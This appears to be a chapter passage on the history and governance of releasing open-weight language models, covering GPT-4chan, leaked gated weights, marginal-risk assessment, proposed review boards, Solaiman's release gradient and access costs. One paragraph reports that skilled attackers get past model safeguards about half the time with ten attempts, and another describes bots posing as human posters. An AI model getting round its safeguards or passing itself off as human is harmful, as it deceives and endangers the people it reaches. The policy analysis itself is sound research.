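In 2022, critics of open release worried mostly about disinformation, spam, extremist text and abuse. Less than six weeks before BLOOM came out, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, gave them an example. He fine-tuned GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's open-weight models, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users write racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. According to the online magazine The Gradient (2022), bots using the resulting model, GPT-4chan, posed as people and wrote over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Kilcher also uploaded the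 model's weights to Hugging Face.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered text. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, joined the discussion and also objected to the free download. Medical researchers often have to describe their project and sign an agreement to get sensitive data, and Oakden-Rayner thought dangerous models should have a similar system.

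Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". The company had still decided to keep the model, because researchers might learn from it, provided that it carried warnings and that visitors could not try it on the page. Another user pointed out that these conditions missed the main danger, that people would download the model and automate their posts. Fortune (2022) reported that on 7 June Delangue announced that his staff had rushed out a feature for gating downloads. Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

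Kilcher challenged his critics to name any harm from the model's release that would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He had not published the code for his bots, and he said most websites would have blocked them. The Gradient replied that people who wanted to automate hate speech no longer had to train a model for it. The two sides disagreed about how much work the release saved such people, which nobody measured.

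Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford condemning the deployment of the bots, but many people who objected to the deployment did not oppose open models. BLOOM's licence would have prohibited what Kilcher did, since his bots did not disclose that a machine was writing. The licence might have deterred him, because he worked under his own name. But only an API provider could have refused to train the model on those posts.

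### Do gates hold?

Gated downloads are supposed to keep weights away from people like that without shutting out researchers. Two well-known gates failed quickly. In August 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator to researchers first and promised a public release soon (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that 4chan users reportedly made pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the public release to 22 August, so the weights were about to become public anyway, and the leak mainly took away time Stability AI had set aside for preparation.

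Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, the language model that followed OPT, to approved researchers and government organisations. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the weights on 4chan on 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking applications. Anyone could then download and alter the model. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

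A gate is only as reliable as its least reliable user, so it gets weaker as the developer admits more people. Suppose each of the 668 entities that Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸ ≈ 0.49

or about one in two. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but it shows why careful screening of each applicant may not be enough.

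Solaiman still counts an unreliable gate as a barrier, because some people will not bother to look for a leaked copy or will not want to break the terms. This is a reasonable argument for gates against casual misuse, but a weak one if the developer fears a few determined attackers, who need only one leaked copy.

### Did BLOOM add to the danger?

BLOOM's defenders did not need to show that the model was harmless. Teven Le Scao's argument was that similar models already existed, so the release would change little. Researchers now call the harm that a release adds its marginal risk:

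marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for it in six steps. An analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. establish how serious the threat is without open models
3. establish what defences already exist
4. look for evidence that open models make the threat worse
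5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of its steps. The studies therefore did not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger, though this does not make them wrong. The 25 authors include Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Joelle Pineau of Meta, whose employers publish open models, but they did not dismiss every concern about such models.

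They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let unskilled users make them of a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can take them out of circulation, and the remaining defence is to stop people from distributing the images and the models adapted to make them.

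BLOOM probably added little to the risk of abuse in English, given what people could already use in July 2022. OpenAI had dropped its waiting list for GPT-3, so people in supported countries could get access quickly, though OpenAI supervised its use. Several smaller models were free to download. A spammer would have needed 352 GB of memory to hold BLOOM's weights, whereas Kilcher had used the far smaller GPT-J. BLOOM may have added more risk in other languages, because OPT and EleutherAI's models were trained mostly on English text.

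The model's quality also matters, since a spammer has little use for a large model that writes worse than a small one. Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compared BLOOM, OPT-175B, GPT-3 and other models on a common set of tests, which covered toxicity and bias as well as accuracy. Such tests can compare models' output, but they do not measure how much easier a model makes it to run a harassment or disinformation campaign.

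Misuse of BLOOM is also hard to count. OpenAI found its hundreds of abusers because it could see what they were doing. BigScience could not see what people did when they ran BLOOM themselves, and the reader of a spam message usually cannot tell which model wrote it. A lack of reported misuse would therefore be weak evidence that none took place.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Repeated use of the test may also hide a large increase in risk. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already available for download, each release may seem to add little risk even when the releases together add a lot.

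### Stronger open-weight models

Open-weight models have become far more capable since BLOOM. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model in early 2025 that was comparable to OpenAI's at software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead within months, and DeepSeek then nearly caught up again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in November 2025.

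The same update found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. This weakens the case for restriction somewhat, because keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Providers of closed models can at least notice attacks and change the safeguards. The next full edition of the report, published in February 2026, found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model is open-weight, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD (2026).

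BLOOM and the newer models differ in capability, so these assessments are not evidence that BLOOM was dangerous, nor can BLOOM's record be used to show that the newer models are safe. A model that gives little help with cyberattacks adds little to the risk of them, even if anyone can download it. Similarly, OpenAI's 2024 submission said that it thought the loss of safeguards had limited consequences for the models of that time, because even its best ones were not especially risky, but that it expected this to matter more if a future model proved capable of severe harm. It recommended that developers, before publishing a model's weights, test what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning it.

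Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Both conditions could change. OpenAI had seen no significant misuse of GPT-2, but it still did not openly release the stronger GPT-3 the following year.

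## From open or closed to degrees of release

On 17 May 2022, eight weeks before BLOOM came out, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that AI developers took different positions on releasing foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. BigScience, Meta and EleutherAI favoured broadly open release. OpenAI preferred to widen access in stages and gave the public only an API. Microsoft restricted its API to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

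The four Stanford researchers took no side, but they objected that each developer was deciding alone. One developer could decide for everyone by releasing something dangerous, and each would have to rediscover harms that others had already found. The researchers thought the important question was how the research community should decide about releases.

### Four questions about a release

Liang and colleagues broke a release decision down into four questions, and considered only access for outside researchers, not commercial products.

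A developer can release assets that let people use an existing model or assets that help them build their own. The most limited way to give access to an existing model is to run tests on a researcher's behalf, which keeps the model under close control but is slow. An API gives researchers more freedom, and the weights give them more still. The developer can also provide deep access without a download by letting researchers work with the weights on a machine it controls. To build their own model, people can use a paper, the code, the training data and computing power. A detailed enough paper could amount to releasing the model to anyone who can afford to repeat the work, although Meta's logbook for OPT-175B showed how much a paper usually leaves out.

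**To whom?** Liang and colleagues drew three widening circles: colleagues the developer trusts, people who apply and win approval, and the general public.

They wanted developers to widen access in steps, and only once certain conditions were met. Before a public release, for example, researchers should have had time to analyse the model, and it should have passed a safety standard.

A developer should maintain a released model as it would software, giving users somewhere to report faults and warning them before changing or withdrawing the model.

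The three models from 2020 and 2022 compare as follows:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What?** | A paper and an API | Weights, training code and logbook | Weights, checkpoints, code and part of the data |
| **To whom?** | Approved applicants, later the public in supported countries | Approved researchers | Anyone who accepts the licence |
| **When?** | Gradually | Gradually, as Meta approved applications | All at once, six days after training ended |
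| **How?** | OpenAI monitors use and can change or retire the model | Meta checks applicants and can end their right of use | A licence forbids harmful uses; users can comment on a public page |

Meta and BigScience were both in the "broadly open" camp in May 2022, but they differed on who could get access. Meta screened applicants, which was closer to OpenAI's approach with its early API than to BLOOM's release, although approved applicants received much more from Meta than from OpenAI.

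BLOOM did worst on timing. Outsiders had no chance to study the finished model in the six days before its public release, though BigScience's participants could test earlier checkpoints during the four months of training. BLOOM did better on feedback because its public discussion page was the kind of channel the Stanford group had in mind. OpenAI gave GPT-3's users six months' notice before shutting the model down.

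### The proposed review board

To turn these questions into shared norms, Liang and colleagues proposed a foundation models review board. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goal, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
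3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review the proposal and can question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

If a researcher had wanted to trace GPT-3's violent sentences about Muslims to its training text, as BigScience's participants later did for BLOOM, the board could have recommended that OpenAI let the researcher search the corpus without handing over a copy. Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop from many such decisions, because it is easier to judge one project with one model than to agree on a general rule. They wanted the board to include members from universities, companies and civil society, since the public would have little reason to trust a board that developers dominated.

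The weak point was that the developer had the final say. A company could ignore the board, and the only consequence would be that others could see it had done so. The board would also have had little to do for a model like BLOOM, because nobody needs permission to study weights that anyone can download. It could have helped mainly with access to the restricted part of the training data.

The proposal's acknowledgements thank people from several camps, including Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face; Susan Zhang, the first author of Meta's OPT paper; and Toby Shevlane, who had proposed structured access. The proposed review board does not appear to have ever started work. In a July 2022 story carried by WHYY, Liang said that competitive pressure was one reason most technology companies did not collaborate on community norms. Solaiman wrote the following February that discussions about safe release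 still had no standards body or default convener, although she credited the Stanford proposal with making room for such discussions. In June 2023 researchers from Liang's centre and from Princeton advised the US Department of Commerce on AI accountability. Their submission, which Stanford HAI (2023) published, recommended monitoring the AI supply chain, public evaluations of models and research on safeguards for open models, but did not recommend a review board.

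Companies set up their own access programmes for researchers instead. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, including Liang and Bommasani, criticised these programmes in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They reported that some applicants never got an answer and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. Companies had also suspended researchers' accounts without warning. The complaints about applications came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they do not show how common the problem was. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers' accounts to protect, which would have moved part of the decision outside the company.

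In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers in August 2024 and found that they still controlled which researchers got access. OpenAI, for instance, had acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and had since recruited more widely. None of the leading developers let researchers see the training data. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independently run access programme, which would fill much the same gap that the board was meant to fill two years earlier.

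### Solaiman's six levels

Irene Solaiman arranged the choices on a single scale in February 2023, seven months after BLOOM's release. She called it a gradient, from fully closed to fully open:

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully closed** | At most an announcement and selected results | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| **Gradual or staged** | More access as time passes | GPT-2 |
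| **Hosted** | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| **API** | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| **Downloadable** | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| **Fully open** | Every component | GPT-J, BLOOM |

As a system moves toward the open end of the scale, outsiders can audit it more thoroughly and more people can do research on it, but the developer has less control over the risks. Closed systems also concentrate power in a few rich companies, whose staff decide which problems matter. Solaiman did not recommend one level for every model.

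The six levels do not form a fully consistent scale. Staged release describes how access changes over time, and a staged model can end up at any level. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, for example, would count as downloadable today. Screening is also a separate choice, since a developer can require applications for a hosted model, an API or a download. OPT-175B, which required an application, therefore shares a level with models that anyone can download. The Stanford questions handle such cases better because they separate who gets access from what those users receive.

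Whether BLOOM belongs at the top level depends on which of Solaiman's two standards one applies. BLOOM fails the strict standard, which requires a public download of every component, because its training corpus, ROOTS, was not fully available that way. Solaiman also says that a basic level of access and documentation for each component is enough. BLOOM probably meets that standard, since people could search ROOTS and read about it. The use restrictions in BLOOM's licence do not affect its level, because Solaiman treats licences as a safeguard that a developer can add to any kind of release. A stricter description of BLOOM is a downloadable model with unusually complete supporting material.

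Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which funded her research and had coordinated BigScience, and that is a reason to check her classification of BLOOM as "fully open". But the label was not simply praise, because she also associated dangers with full openness.

Others also stopped dividing models into open and closed. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) used three groups: fully closed models, those with limited access, such as GPT-4, and more open ones, such as Meta's Llama 2. Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), which summarises a Princeton-Stanford workshop, reports that William Isaac of Google DeepMind spoke of a gradient. He thought that very open releases made a model harder to steer and that the wider community learned less from very closed ones.

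### What later projects took from BLOOM

The idea that release is a matter of degree predates BLOOM. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Liang and colleagues cited a 2021 argument that release was not a yes-or-no decision. BLOOM became one of the best-known examples on this scale, but it is harder to establish whether it also changed what developers did.

In *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI*, Liang called BigScience's community-building "phenomenal" but did not expect BLOOM to change much about how language models were developed, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were "still blazing ahead". Teven Le Scao of BigScience did not think one model would change history, but he expected a good open model that researchers could work on to matter in the long run.

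GPT-SW3, a family of models for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, is the clearest case of influence on a release plan. In *GPT-SW3*, Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) describe a compromise between openness and caution. AI Sweden, which led the project, first gave the weights only to Nordic organisations and individuals who wanted them for research. Its staff checked each application by hand, and users had to accept a slightly modified version of BigScience's RAIL. After about six months without significant flaws or harmful effects, the developers let anyone download the weights under a slightly modified Apache 2 licence, which permits commercial use.

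This is close to what Liang and colleagues had recommended, with access moving from approved applicants to the public once a condition had been met. Ekgren and colleagues refer readers to Solaiman's discussion of release strategies, but they do not cite the Liang proposal as their model. They also credit ROOTS and DeepMind's Gopher as inspirations for the rules they used to filter their training text.

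Unlike BigScience, AI Sweden combined the licence with screening, and it replaced the licence when it dropped the screening. The trial was a weak test of public misuse, since Nordic researchers who had explained their plans were unlikely to run spam campaigns, but it was better suited to finding faults in the model.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led Apertus, a later multilingual project that produced two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge BLOOM but do not claim that their models descend from it. They complain that most supposedly open models come without their training data, and name BigScience among a few notable exceptions. They also list BLOOM and two other model families as exceptions to the usual neglect of smaller languages. But they date the growth of open language models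 from EleutherAI's GPT-J in 2021, a year before BLOOM.

The two projects had similar aims, and Apertus went further in both language coverage and data handling. It trained on text in 1,811 languages, compared with BLOOM's 46, and about 40% of the text was not in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web. They published the scripts for reconstructing the training data, so outsiders can repeat the preparation, which outsiders could not do for the whole of ROOTS. Apertus is therefore a successor in spirit, but the acknowledgement shows only that its developers knew BLOOM and thought well of it.

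Ekgren and colleagues noticed that most large models from 2020 and 2021 stayed private, while from 2022 onwards more and more developers let people download theirs. Their list of 30 models with at least 20 billion parameters marks 15 as open. BLOOM came out near the start of this shift, but its timing does not show that it caused the change. OPT-175B came out two months earlier, and GPT-NeoX-20B before that, so Meta did not need BLOOM's example to begin publishing weights. The list also gives OPT-175B and BLOOM the same "yes" for openness, which hides differences in how they were released.

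Liang's forecast has been fairly accurate for the companies he named. GPT-4 was available only through interfaces that OpenAI and its partners ran. OpenAI published an open-weight model in 2025, after testing its risks, but that decision has no known link to BLOOM. BLOOM had more effect outside the leading companies, on the Swedish release plan and on the licence that Stable Diffusion's developers adapted.

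### Who can use a released model

By 2025 Solaiman thought her gradient left out something important, because it showed what a developer had made available but not whether people could use it. In a talk that May, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had run one on their own machine. Far fewer had run one themselves.

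*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divided access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability covers interfaces, software tools and the skill they demand. Utility is whether the model can do what the user wants, for example in the user's language. The group included people from Hugging Face, Stanford, EleutherAI and the Center for AI Safety, and not every author endorsed every point.

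They worked out the cost of hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. At 2 bytes for each parameter, the weights take up 810 GB. The longest inputs need another 123 GB. An H100 processor has 80 GB of memory and cost about $25,000, so a user needs

(810 + 123) / 80 ≈ 11.7, or 12 processors

12 × $25,000 = $300,000

That excludes the cost of servers and electricity. Storing each parameter in 1 byte lowers the minimum to eight processors, or $200,000. BLOOM is smaller, with 352 GB of weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone. By that estimate, BLOOM needs roughly 422 GB, or six H100s at a total of $150,000.

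Most people would therefore pay somebody else to run either model, in which case an open-weight model is not necessarily cheaper. In early 2025, hosts charged about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights it kept private. DeepSeek's V3, another open-weight model, cost far less than both, at no more than $0.27 and $1.10. Prices change quickly, but these show that a model's position on the gradient does not determine who can afford it.

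The same barriers can also keep out people with bad intentions. Poor universities and small-time fraudsters both struggle to run a very large model, and a simple interface helps both. In her talk, Solaiman cited the man who used ChatGPT while planning to blow up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel, which he did on 1 January 2025. He needed no technical skill, and the model's weights were private. Even an API provider finds such use hard to monitor when millions of requests arrive each day.

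Supporting a neglected language also brings both benefits and risks. The model becomes useful to people who speak the language, including those who want to abuse the model, and the developer may have few people who can check the output. BigScience wanted to serve communities that speak such languages, but for many of them BLOOM was easier to obtain than to use.

Developers have found more ways to set different levels of access. Alibaba released the smaller models in its Qwen2 family under permissive licences and the larger ones under stricter terms, much as Meta had screened applicants only for the largest OPT model. For training data, Solaiman and colleagues list several options between publishing it and keeping it secret, such as statistics about the data, legal requests and limited search functions like the ROOTS search tool.

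The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course on data too. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of what they trained on, but not the data itself. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the Act also requires risk assessments and adversarial testing for models that pose systemic risks, but doesn't specify what access outside researchers should get. Developers still decide how much access to give, as they did in 2022.
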